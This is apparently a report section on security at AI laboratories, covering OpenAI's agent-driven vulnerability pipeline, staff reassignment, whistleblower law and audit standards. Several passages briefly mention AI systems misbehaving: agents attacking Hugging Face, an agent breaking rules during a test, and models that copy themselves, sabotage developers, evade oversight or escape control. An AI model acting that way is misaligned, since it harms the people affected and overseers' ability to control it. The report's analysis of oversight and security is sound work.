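OpenAI has turned the sprint into a continuing process that it calls the Defense Factory. The process begins with an inventory of systems. Codex helped combine cloud records, deployment settings and ownership records into a map linking each exposed service to its code and the team responsible for it. Staff also collected existing reports of weaknesses into one backlog.

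Teams sensibly started repairs before the inventory was finished, and they closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. This suggests that OpenAI already knew about some of these problems and could have fixed them earlier if it had given the work enough people or a higher priority.

The next step is discovery, in which AI agents search the code for routes an attacker might take. OpenAI adds weaknesses that other people or tools have already reported. Agents then rate how serious each finding is. At first their ratings were too broad and changed with the wording of their instructions, so staff recorded the ratings that human reviewers would give and tested the agents against them. OpenAI also stopped sending findings to teams until it had improved its detection of duplicates, and eventually identified 37% of findings as repeats.

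In the third step, dynamic validation, agents try to reproduce each weakness in an isolated copy of the running service. The copies were hard to build. If a copy lacks a component of the real service, the test may fail even though the weakness is real. OpenAI therefore began with services that it could run reliably, and worked on distinguishing tests that found nothing from tests that never ran properly. The agents reproduced 19.5% of findings, and the false-positive rate after this step was 0.81%.

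Agents then match each confirmed weakness to a team, and people handle the unclear cases. Teams accepted 90.6% of these assignments, although OpenAI claims that every finding has a verified owner.

In the last step, repair, Codex wrote all the patches, and agents tested whether each one fixed the vulnerability without breaking anything else. People reviewed the consequential changes. OpenAI then found that some patches engineers had approved weren't yet running on all its machines. It now checks more fixes after deployment, but it hasn't let software reopen cases automatically because some fixes are still waiting to be deployed. OpenAI rolled back 0.53% of fixes.

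### What the percentages could mean

OpenAI doesn't say what the 19.5% is a percentage of. If it began with 1,000 findings, removing the duplicates would leave 630. The number of reproduced weaknesses would be 195 if OpenAI used the first total and about 123 if it used the second.

| For 1,000 initial findings | If 19.5% is a share of all 1,000 | If it is a share of the 630 distinct findings |
|---|---|---|
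| Weaknesses reproduced | 195 | About 123 |
| Distinct findings not reproduced | 435 | About 507 |
| Assignments that teams reject (9.4%) | About 18 | About 12 |
| Fixes that engineers roll back (0.53%) | About 1 | Fewer than 1 |

The second row assumes that the 195 contain no duplicates. A third possibility is that OpenAI counted only findings on services that the agents could run. If the agents could run half of the 630, they would have reproduced about 61.

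The hundreds of findings that the agents did not reproduce matter more than the few errors among those they did. Many were probably false, but some may have been real weaknesses in services that the agents couldn't copy. A laboratory should separate findings that were tested and not reproduced from those that nobody could test, because closing an untested finding may leave a real weakness in place. The 0.81% figure measures only false alarms, not real weaknesses that the test missed.

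The low rollback rate is also only partly reassuring, because engineers usually roll back a patch when it breaks something. A patch that breaks nothing but fails to fix the vulnerability could stay in place for months unless somebody attacks the system again. OpenAI closed the 53 issues from the first day before it discovered the gap between approved and deployed fixes, and it doesn't say whether anyone went back to check them.

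OpenAI also sells the tools involved, and it ends its account by inviting readers to apply for its cyber models and use its Codex Security plugin. OpenAI chose which figures to publish, though they may well be accurate. It left out the total number of findings, the length of the sprint and the hours people worked, which a customer would need to calculate the cost of each repair. In its *Defense Factory playbook*, OpenAI advises other companies to measure human effort and cost.

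### Problems that the companies or their staff have reported

The clearest drawback is delayed work. If Anthropic's 150 engineers spent an average of ten weeks on security work, the company gave up 1,500 person-weeks of product development, or about 30 years of one person's work. This is only a rough indication, because Anthropic doesn't say how long the average stay was. The researchers came from pretraining and reinforcement learning, not from the safety teams.

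OpenAI's research slowed as well. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks while it hardened its research environments. Its largest planned training run was also on hold at the time. Brockman called the changes to many of the company's processes very painful, according to Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026). These delays were part of the same security push, but OpenAI doesn't attribute them to a shortage of researchers. A laboratory measuring how reassignment affects its research should count such pauses separately.

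Busy people may also dismiss warnings. By the spring, Anthropic's system for vetting training environments was "under strain", and a person had to decide on each environment it flagged. Some reviewers wrongly dismissed flags as false alarms. Anthropic doesn't attribute this to pressure, but reviewers with a growing queue have an obvious reason to prefer the quicker answer. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

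A *New York Times* report, carried in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, describes this pressure more explicitly. Two OpenAI employees warned that the company wasn't monitoring new models properly during tests, and executives replied that the tests had to proceed quickly to release the models on time. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously. This happened before the code red, so reassignment didn't cause it, but a sprint with its own deadline could create the same temptation to rush.

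Frequent moves can also unsettle people. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that some employees saw repeated reshuffles at OpenAI as a sign of instability. They were reacting to departures and reorganisations among senior staff, and no one has reported the same complaint about the security sprint. Still, an engineer who has had three managers in a year may doubt that a new assignment is temporary.

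### Risks that follow from the design of a surge

The remaining risks are inferences. They follow from moving many people quickly into sensitive work, but neither company has reported that they caused harm.

Newcomers need access to the systems they are supposed to repair, just when the laboratory is trying to reduce access. The section on vetting used an invented figure of a 0.1% chance per person per year of being compromised. At that rate, if 150 newcomers have access for ten weeks, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 2.8%. If nobody removes their access for a year, it is about 14%. The laboratory can also limit how much of the backlog each newcomer sees, since an engineer repairing one service doesn't need to read about weaknesses in the other hundred.

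Newcomers also take up the time of the specialists who have to teach them. If a laboratory with 30 security specialists borrows 150 engineers who each need four hours of help a week, the specialists will spend 600 hours a week helping them. That is 20 hours per specialist, or half of a normal week. They must fit their monitoring and investigations into the other half, and they often have to answer alerts at night too. Software engineers have an old rule of thumb that adding people to a late project makes it later, for much the same reason.

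The load on specialists depends a good deal on when engineers arrive. Suppose engineers join in three groups of 50, two weeks apart, and each needs four hours of help a week for the first two weeks and one hour a week after that. The load peaks in the fifth and sixth weeks, when 50 people need four hours and 100 need one, for a total of 300 hours a week, or ten for each specialist. The laboratory gets its full workforce a month later than if everyone joined at once, but its specialists never lose more than a quarter of their time.

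People may also certify their own work. An engineer who wants to return to a favourite project has a reason to decide that a repair is finished, as does a manager who wants the engineer back. The same problem arises when one copy of a model checks another copy's patch. At OpenAI, people review consequential changes and verify deployed fixes, which helps as long as they have enough time to do it properly.

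Burnout usually means lasting exhaustion from work stress, often with cynicism and a feeling of achieving little. Incident responders seem especially exposed to it because they work odd hours and can't predict when the next emergency will start. Moving engineers and researchers into urgent security work puts many more people in that position. Anthropic's effort lasted about two months or more for most teams, and OpenAI told staff that the same urgency would continue after the sprint.

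Neither company's account includes hours worked, sick leave or resignations, so outsiders can't tell whether staff burned out. Brockman told Stratechery that software engineers are working harder than ever because any time their AI agents spend idle is lost, but he was talking about engineers in general. He also fondly recalled a 24-hour sprint at the payments company Stripe in which nobody slept. Planning ten weeks of security work that way would be unwise, especially when the work includes approving changes to hundreds of systems.

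Secrecy can make exhaustion worse. An engineer repairing a serious weakness may not be allowed to tell friends, a partner or even their old team what the problem is. Colleagues see only that the engineer has stopped answering messages, and the engineer can't easily explain why they need help. OpenAI already restricts where staff may discuss some projects, so this could easily happen there, although no account of its sprint mentions it. A laboratory can reduce the strain by naming a manager and a counsellor who are allowed to hear about the work.

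### Selecting, training and relieving people

A laboratory can deal with most of these risks before anyone changes jobs. The first step is to name one executive who can release people from other departments and one person who runs the work each day. OpenAI recommends this arrangement in its playbook. Sottiaux is a natural choice for the executive role because he can stop product work, but he will face pressure to restart it. The chief information security officer should therefore have a say in when the surge ends.

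Together they write down what the surge covers and ask someone outside the security team what is missing. At Anthropic, a person who ran evaluations with outside partners might have pointed out that the plan omitted those evaluations.

Managers then choose people according to the systems that need repair. Someone who built a service is valuable for fixing it, but another person should approve the fix. Each product team also has to keep enough people to run its service safely, since a neglected service can develop new weaknesses while its engineers repair old ones. It makes sense to ask for volunteers for night work and to let people decline for family or health reasons without telling the whole team why.

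Each newcomer gets access only to the assigned systems, and only until the assignment ends. Newcomers can do much of their work on isolated copies, as OpenAI's agents do, and don't need access to the live service until a fix is ready.

Training can be short if the first tasks are simple. A newcomer might spend one day learning the rules for handling sensitive findings and reporting mistakes, then practice on a few repairs that a specialist has already completed. Specialists could hold group question sessions at fixed hours instead of helping people one at a time. OpenAI keeps notes on each system's security alongside its code, so people and agents don't have to start every investigation from scratch.

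AI tools also need a gradual introduction. Brockman, in *The Defender's Window*, suggests starting with an agent that can only read alerts people have already resolved. The agent recommends what to do, and a person makes every decision. If its recommendations prove reliable, the company lets it sort live alerts, and later lets it close a few narrow types of false alarm. This order also suits a surge, because newcomers can practise on the same resolved alerts.

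The timetable has to include relief, because people rarely ask for it in an emergency. Suppose eight specialists are each on call one week in eight. If the surge takes four of them full-time, the other four are on call one week in four, and newcomers also turn to them with questions. The laboratory could train some product engineers to take the simpler night shifts, keep at least two days a week free of teaching for specialists, and give everyone time off at the end. Airlines limit pilots' working hours because tired people make mistakes, but there is no evidence yet on the right limit for security work at an AI laboratory.

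### Deciding when people can go back

Anthropic was right to set exit criteria for each team, because without them a temporary assignment can drag on or end as soon as a product deadline approaches. Good criteria describe the state of a system rather than the amount of work done. The examples below are suggestions, because Anthropic hasn't published its criteria.

| Aim | Weak criterion | Better criterion | Who checks |
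|---|---|---|---|
| Repair known weaknesses | The team has closed all urgent findings | Testers can no longer reproduce any urgent finding on the live system | A tester from another team |
| Block outgoing traffic | The team has reviewed its connections | The system blocks everything by default, and each exception has an owner and an expiry date | An infrastructure security engineer |
| Answer alerts | Everyone has attended the training | A person responds to an unannounced test alert within 30 minutes, by day and by night | The detection team |
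| Hand over the work | The team has written its notes | A permanent employee completes one repair using only the notes | That employee's manager |

The laboratory should set these criteria before the surge begins, when nobody knows which teams will struggle to meet them. It also needs a limit on how long people stay, because keeping the same tired engineers until they meet the criteria would encourage them to do so in the easiest way. If a team hasn't met its criteria after 12 weeks, for example, an executive could extend the assignment, send in new people or accept the remaining risk in writing.

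When a team has met its criteria, its members return to their old jobs, and the laboratory removes their temporary access the same day. A second check about three months later would show whether the repairs have lasted. Managers should count the security work in performance reviews, because otherwise people will avoid the next surge. If someone's work was secret, the head of security can give their manager a short assessment that leaves out the details. Some people may prefer to stay in security, and a laboratory that has trouble hiring security staff should make this easy, since it has already seen how well they do the job.

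### A short surge or permanent staff

The length of an emergency reassignment should depend on how much people have to learn. Askhoma's *OpenAI Launches Full-Scale Effort to Patch Open-Source Bugs* describes a five-day sprint in which 25 engineers at Trail of Bits, a security firm, worked on weaknesses in open-source software. They made up about a fifth of the firm's workforce. Five days can be enough for people who do similar work all year, but product engineers may spend most of that time learning what to do. OpenAI's playbook sets out a six-week plan, with urgent repairs from the start alongside the slower work of building inventories and test environments.

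Six weeks of hard work won't help for long if new weaknesses appear faster than the permanent staff can repair them. For example, a laboratory might have 1,200 known weaknesses and find 40 more each week, while its permanent staff repair 30. It could borrow engineers to repair another 120 a week for ten weeks, hire permanent staff to repair another 15 a week, or do both.

| Choice | Known weaknesses after ten weeks | What happens later |
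|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 1,300 | The backlog grows by 10 a week |
| Surge only | 100 | It passes 1,200 again after a little more than two years |
| Permanent hires only | 1,150 | It takes another four and a half years or so to clear |
| Both | 0 | The permanent staff can keep up |

The example overstates how much new hires would achieve, because finding them would take months. It also treats all weaknesses as equally serious, although a surge that repairs the 50 worst may do more good than hires who repair hundreds of small ones. But it shows why a laboratory may need both a surge and new hires. A surge is good for clearing a backlog and making one-time changes, such as retiring old systems. Monitoring, investigations and checking new code are ongoing work, so a laboratory that staffs them with borrowed engineers will have to borrow engineers again.

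AI tools may reduce the number of permanent staff a laboratory needs. OpenAI already uses its models to look for flaws, and Brockman says he doesn't want them simply to produce more findings for people to check. If this works, the number of new weaknesses in the example would fall below 40 a week, and each engineer could repair more. The number could also rise for a while, since better tools will find old weaknesses that nobody had noticed.

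When Stratechery's interviewer asked why OpenAI hadn't done this work before its agents attacked Hugging Face, Brockman replied that a sprint a couple of months earlier would have achieved much less because the models were less capable. That may be true of finding obscure flaws with AI, but it is a weaker excuse for leaving known problems unfixed. People could have closed at least some of the 53 first-day issues without a better model. A laboratory can fix known problems now and search for others again when its tools improve.

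OpenAI seems to have chosen repeated surges. In its November announcement, reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, the company calls the planned exercise with Cathedral its "next internal security sprint". Another sprint could help test new models and train more engineers, but it could also mean that the permanent staff haven't kept up since the first one. OpenAI could check by recording when each problem it finds first appeared in its systems. If most date from after the first sprint, the company needs more permanent staff or better checks on new code. If most are older, the first sprint missed them.

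## Protecting staff who raise concerns

Monitoring tools that detect theft by laboratory staff can also flag staff who raise concerns. An engineer who copies a security report to show the board may set off the same alert as one who copies it for a competitor, and an investigator will ask both who else has seen it. Yet laboratories depend on their staff to warn them about weaknesses. The engineer who runs a test environment knows whether anybody is watching it, while a regulator would have to think to ask. If engineers expect to be investigated when they report a weakness, some will not report it, and it will remain unfixed.

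### Warnings inside OpenAI

Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, some employees were raising concerns about the company's security with senior leaders and the board, according to five people who spoke to Reuters for its November 2026 article, carried by NDTV. The employees argued that controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily get sensitive information about OpenAI's technology. They worried about the shared code repository and about the company keeping much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Some afterward thought that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

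OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, replied that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. She said its recent actions "show that program doing its job". That may be true of 2026, but it doesn't explain what leaders did with the earlier warnings. The five people may not be typical, since employees whose advice was rejected have more reason to talk to a reporter.

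Some later warnings are better documented, because *The New York Times* saw the messages. DT Next reports that they included the two employees' emails about poor monitoring of model tests, sent months before the Hugging Face breach. The employees say no extra security measures followed. Staff also asked about vulnerabilities in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety, and say the company dismissed their questions or acted too slowly. A spokesperson said OpenAI has internal channels for safety concerns.

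Staff warnings sometimes change decisions at OpenAI. In September 2026 the company said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised security concerns. By then it had been through the Hugging Face incident and was under public scrutiny, so the decision doesn't show that the same warning would have worked a year earlier.

Employees without connections might struggle to get a concern to the right people, as one outside researcher did. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security risks, said his team's report about a serious flaw stalled in OpenAI's bug bounty programme. It reached the right engineers only after he wrote to friends at the company and to Dane Stuckey, its security chief. A junior engineer may not have friends in the right department, and may be reluctant to write to an executive about a problem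 in that executive's own area.

### The Aschenbrenner case

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo about security. Three people told Reuters that its title was "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He gave his account of what followed in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

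Aschenbrenner said he wrote a memo about OpenAI's security, which he thought was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He shared it with a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, most of whom called it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members.

Reuters connects this to a breach in which an outsider took details about GPT-4. OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that executives told staff and the board about the breach in April 2023. They didn't tell law enforcement, because they believed the hacker had no link to a foreign government.

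Aschenbrenner says that leaders were very unhappy that he had gone to the board, and that human resources gave him an official warning. He says somebody there told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party. He also concedes that he wasn't always diplomatic.

OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024, ostensibly over a different document. Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that the company had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner says his "leak" was brainstorming notes about future safety and security measures that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. He says sharing such notes was normal at OpenAI and that he had first removed a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general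 intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) by 2027 or 2028.

He says OpenAI also accused him of not being forthcoming during the investigation and objected to how he had discussed policy with outsiders. But he says the company told him that this was "a firing and not a warning" because of the earlier warning over the memo.

OpenAI didn't respond when Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarised the interview. In July its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said that OpenAI valued the concerns he had raised, that they had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with claims he had since made about its work. Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024) quotes her statement in Hungarian.

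These accounts conflict on whether the memo contributed to his dismissal. An outsider would need the written warning and the record of the dismissal meeting to settle this. OpenAI may be right that sharing the notes was a good enough reason to dismiss him, but it may also have treated him more harshly because of the memo. If it did warn him for writing to directors, that is worrying in itself, because a board can't supervise management using only what management chooses to pass on.

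Aschenbrenner also says the company found the leak by going through all his "digital artifacts" from his time there. A search this broad can make it easy to find a reason to discipline someone. Suppose, for illustration, that each employee has a 30% chance of breaking some minor rule about documents each year, independent of other years. A search of three years of one employee's files would find at least one breach about 66% of the time. A laboratory that searched only its critics could therefore find grounds to discipline most of them, and each case would look fair on its own.

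### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

Aschenbrenner said he turned down close to $1 million in equity because he didn't want to sign an agreement restricting what he could say. His shares had not quite vested, so he hadn't yet fully earned them. Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher who left in 2024, stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), he refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. Vesting matters because a company that threatens vested shares is threatening to take back pay the employee has already earned, rather than offering extra severance in exchange for silence.

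After press coverage, OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because those laws protect reports of illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared weren't illegal.

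### What Californian law protects

California partly addressed that complaint with SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models that took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower section, as published by FindLaw, prohibits developers of these models from punishing or silencing "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency rules. Employees must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and may take it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem.

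Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that this could include anyone working on information security, because its definition of such an incident includes unauthorised access to model weights that causes a loss of property. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, gives a narrower definition that requires death or bodily injury. A court may have to decide which security staff qualify.

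A bigger obstacle for them is the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which the model helps create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. A memo warning that a foreign state could steal the weights might not qualify, because the theft alone isn't one of those incidents. Aschenbrenner would therefore have had an uncertain claim even if the law had existed in 2023.

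A security engineer may do better to compare the weakness with what the company has published. Large developers must publish a description of how they secure unreleased weights, and follow it. A company that doesn't is breaking the law, and an older California statute protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to the government or a manager.

| Situation | Protection under Californian law |
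|---|---|
| A security engineer tells the attorney general that the company isn't following its published security rules | Yes, with reasonable cause to believe it |
| A security engineer tells a manager that too many people can copy the weights | Uncertain, unless the weakness creates a catastrophic risk or breaks a law |
| Managers identify and punish an anonymous reporter who acted in good faith but lacked reasonable cause | The employee was entitled to use the channel but has no clear claim under SB 53 |
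| A contracted tester reports a flaw to the authorities | Probably none, unless a court treats the tester as an employee |
| An employee takes the problem to a newspaper | No explicit protection |

Legislators removed coverage of contractors from the bill before it passed. This is a serious gap, since outside testers may see weaknesses that employees miss. The law also doesn't protect a whistleblower's relatives, although LawAI notes that in the San Francisco area both members of a couple often work in AI.

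Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding any who are accused in the report. LawAI points out that companies can probably still work out who made a report, and that nothing explicitly bars them from trying. In January 2026, LawAI found that OpenAI was the only company publicly known to qualify as a large developer under the law, though the number has probably grown as companies train bigger models.

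Reports to the authorities have somewhat better safeguards. LawAI criticises the lack of confidentiality rules for these reports, but the Assembly committee says that officials who receive a call on the attorney general's hotline must keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review. SB 53 also exempts whistleblowers' reports to the attorney general from public-records requests.

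An employee who sues over retaliation need only show that their report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. This helps employees because motives are hard to establish. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company cited sexual discrimination against a male employee and denied any connection with her objections. She denies the discrimination, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

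The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for each violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much about every ten minutes, so lawsuits by employees are a stronger deterrent. A court can also order temporary relief, and when deciding whether to do so, it must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence.

### Federal and European law

The United States has no whistleblower law specifically for AI. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 was still pending in early November 2026, after he tried to speed it through the Senate in late September. The bill, the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, expressly covers people who report "AI security vulnerabilities", which include lapses that could let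 foreign entities acquire certain AI technology. It would also protect contractors and former employees. Aschenbrenner's memo would fit this bill's protections much better than SB 53's.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover warnings about conduct that is dangerous but legal.

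Congress could also weaken the state rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a proposal that, according to one sponsor's office, would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. It is unclear whether this would affect the whistleblower section of SB 53, which is part of California's labour code.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects a wider range of people. It covers contractors and, as LawAI notes, family members, and the EU's AI Act extends it to people who report breaches of that act. The directive also protects public disclosure under certain conditions. But it works through the national laws of member states, so an engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract shouldn't count on it.

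### A procedure a laboratory could adopt

A laboratory can protect these staff better than the law requires. The following arrangement is a suggestion, and there is no public evidence yet of how well it would work at an AI company.

The channel for raising concerns should be outside the reporting line of anyone whose work staff might criticise, so neither the head of security nor the head of research should run it. In-house lawyers are a poor choice too, because they owe their duty to the company. An outside ombudsman, who receives complaints independently, would be better, provided that only the board can end their contract. The reporting form should run on the ombudsman's own systems, because the laboratory's administrators could otherwise see who had opened it.

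Contractors and former staff should also be able to use the channel. This brings in more warnings and makes anonymous reporters harder to identify. A reporter is still easy to identify if only four people know about a weakness, so the ombudsman should warn the reporter of that before passing anything on. Instead of passing on the report, the ombudsman could perhaps ask for a routine review of several systems, including the one in question.

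Reports need a named recipient on the board, and a deputy in case a report concerns that person. If reports go to the board in general, each director can assume that another is reading them. The recipient would preferably be a director who understands security, such as Paul Nakasone, the former head of the NSA who sits on OpenAI's board.

California's quarterly minimum is too slow for a problem in a running test. An OpenAI team noticed an agent breaking the rules in late May 2026, and a quarterly report could easily have reached directors after the July breach. The ombudsman might acknowledge a report within one working day and decide within two whether it is urgent. The reporter would get a full answer within 30 days, and if any deadline were missed, the report would go straight to the named director. A concern about a live test should go immediately to the on-call responder, who can stop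 the test while others discuss the concern.

Investigators should need independent approval before they examine the messages or files of someone who has raised a concern. However, if only these cases needed approval, telling an investigator to get it would reveal that the person had complained. The laboratory can avoid this by sending every request to read a named person's messages to the same outside lawyer. Only the lawyer checks the name against the ombudsman's confidential list, so the process looks the same to the investigator in every case.

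For someone on the list, the lawyer asks what evidence of wrongdoing existed before the complaint and whether the company has investigated other employees for the same conduct. If the search goes ahead, it covers only the suspected breach and a fixed period. The same lawyer reviews any proposed punishment. Security staff can still preserve logs or cut off access in an emergency without approval, but they need it before reading the person's messages.

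The laboratory should also keep a record of the warnings it rejects. Each entry should give the warning, the reason for rejecting it, the executive who decided and a review date. Executives with limited staff will have to turn down many reasonable requests, so a rejection isn't proof of bad judgement. But if a laboratory rejects 60 warnings in a year and three come true, the director can use the record to check whether those three had something in common, such as the same release deadline. Without it, the director would have to rely on the memories of people who may be defending themselves or may have left.

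### When confidentiality is justified

Laboratories have good reasons to keep secrets. Linwei Ding told a Google investigator that he had uploaded files as evidence of his work, and a whistleblower might give a similar reason for copying documents. If raising a concern gave people immunity from investigation, a thief could raise one to avoid scrutiny. Requiring independent approval avoids this loophole because the lawyer can authorise a search as soon as there is evidence of theft.

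A warning can be dangerous. A detailed memo on how a foreign state might steal the model weights would help that state, and publishing a weakness before it is fixed helps attackers first. Employees can also misjudge what is sensitive. Aschenbrenner removed a mention of the cluster from his notes but left in a timeline that OpenAI considered confidential. His judgement may have been better than the company's, but a laboratory with thousands of staff can't let each of them decide alone what to share with outsiders.

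Some reporting systems protect both secrets and the people who raise concerns. An employee can tell the ombudsman where the evidence is instead of copying it, and the ombudsman can have the laboratory preserve a large batch of records so that nobody can tell which record matters. The technical details go only to the people who will make the repair, while the director needs to know how serious the weakness is, how long the company has known about it and who decided not to fix it. Officials can also handle sensitive reports, since SB 53 requires them to give strong consideration to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before they pass a report to another agency.

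Exit agreements can make the same distinction. A confidentiality clause can protect training methods and unrepaired weaknesses while still allowing lawful reports to the authorities. A non-disparagement clause goes further because it can forbid former employees from expressing opinions that reveal no secrets. Dropping it exposes the laboratory to some embarrassment but doesn't help anyone steal its secrets.

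Going public is the hardest case. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants the federal bill to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. The objection is that an employee may misjudge these conditions, and nobody can take back a published secret. Once the company has missed its deadlines, a narrower rule could protect employees who reveal that a danger exists, but not those who publish details that would help an attacker. An engineer could then tell a newspaper that the laboratory was running dangerous tests without monitoring them, but not how a model might escape.

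## Auditing the programme against standards and laws

An auditor needs records of what a laboratory has done and a standard to compare them with, because they can't wait for staff to report weaknesses. The legal standards are weaker than they look, because most require a company to publish and follow a security plan but let the company decide how demanding the plan is.

| Rule | Force | What it requires on security and insiders | State in late 2026 |
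|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary, but a recognised way to comply with the binding AI Act | Naming the attackers to stop, including insiders; screening staff; testing defences | Open to signatories since 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Binding | A published plan for securing unreleased weights and managing risks from internal use | In force since January 2026 |
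| New York, RAISE Act | Binding | Almost the same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Binding | Almost the same, plus a yearly independent audit | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Six companies signed on 29 September 2026 |
| NIST's control overlays | Guidance | Security controls adapted to AI developers | In preparation |

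### The European Code

The Code chapter for the most advanced models, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, has the most detailed text on insiders. Each company that signs must set a "Security Goal" naming the attackers its defences should stop, including insiders. The company then adopts the measures in an appendix or explains how its alternatives achieve the same result.

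Four of these measures deal with insiders. The company checks the backgrounds of employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights, including those who run the access systems. It trains staff to recognise and report insider threats. It also sandboxes its models and checks training data for tampering, because under the Code, a model that copies itself or sabotages its developer is also an insider threat.

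Other measures include things an auditor can count. The company keeps a register of every device and location that stores the weights, and checks at least every six months who is allowed to access them. It reports this to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models, without redactions unless a national security law requires them.

The Code is less strict about independent testing. It calls for regular outside security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and a company will rarely judge its own expertise inadequate. It also calls for frequent red-teaming and "periodic personnel integrity testing", but doesn't describe what such a test involves. Having an authorised employee make a harmless but forbidden transfer might qualify.

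The chapter also covers who should monitor risk, and a company can satisfy this by giving the job to an executive who doesn't also run research or products. An auditor at OpenAI would want to know who has that job, since the July reorganisation put the safety teams under a vice president of research and safety.

Signing the Code is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must still show by other means that it complies with the AI Act. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the Commission could begin fining providers of these models in August 2026.

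### The three state laws

New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's SB 53 is almost identical. The duty therefore covers tampering as well as theft, including by insiders, but it doesn't cover the training methods that RAND's experts found very hard to protect. Companies must also explain how they manage catastrophic risks from their own use of their models, including the risk that a model gets round their oversight.

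*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* points out that neither law sets a minimum standard for these plans. A laboratory that promises weekly reviews of access to its weights but manages one only every ten days has broken its plan, while one that promises a yearly review and does it has complied, even though its weights are probably less safe. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to keep its promises modest or vague.

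The insurance publisher IRMI confirms that the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An auditor should check the law again then, because a proposal in Congress could still bring the state laws under federal control.

Illinois copied most of this and added an audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit one of the law's most distinctive features, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives its starting date as January 2028. The details are in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the Senate in May 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists no House amendment, and the House approved the bill 110 to 0.

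Under that text, neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. The audit report must assess the company's internal controls and describe any material departure from the law, with the reasons for it. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

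These rules are sensible but leave several gaps for security. The auditor must have experience of working with experts in the safety of frontier models, but the text doesn't mention experts in catching spies. Illinois law requires a plan only from January 2028, so an early audit will have little history to examine. The audit tests compliance, so a laboratory with a modest plan could still get a good report.

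The law also requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours. Unauthorised access to weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A laboratory could probably lose its best model to a spy without having to tell the state, so an auditor shouldn't treat an empty list of reported incidents as evidence that nobody has stolen the weights.

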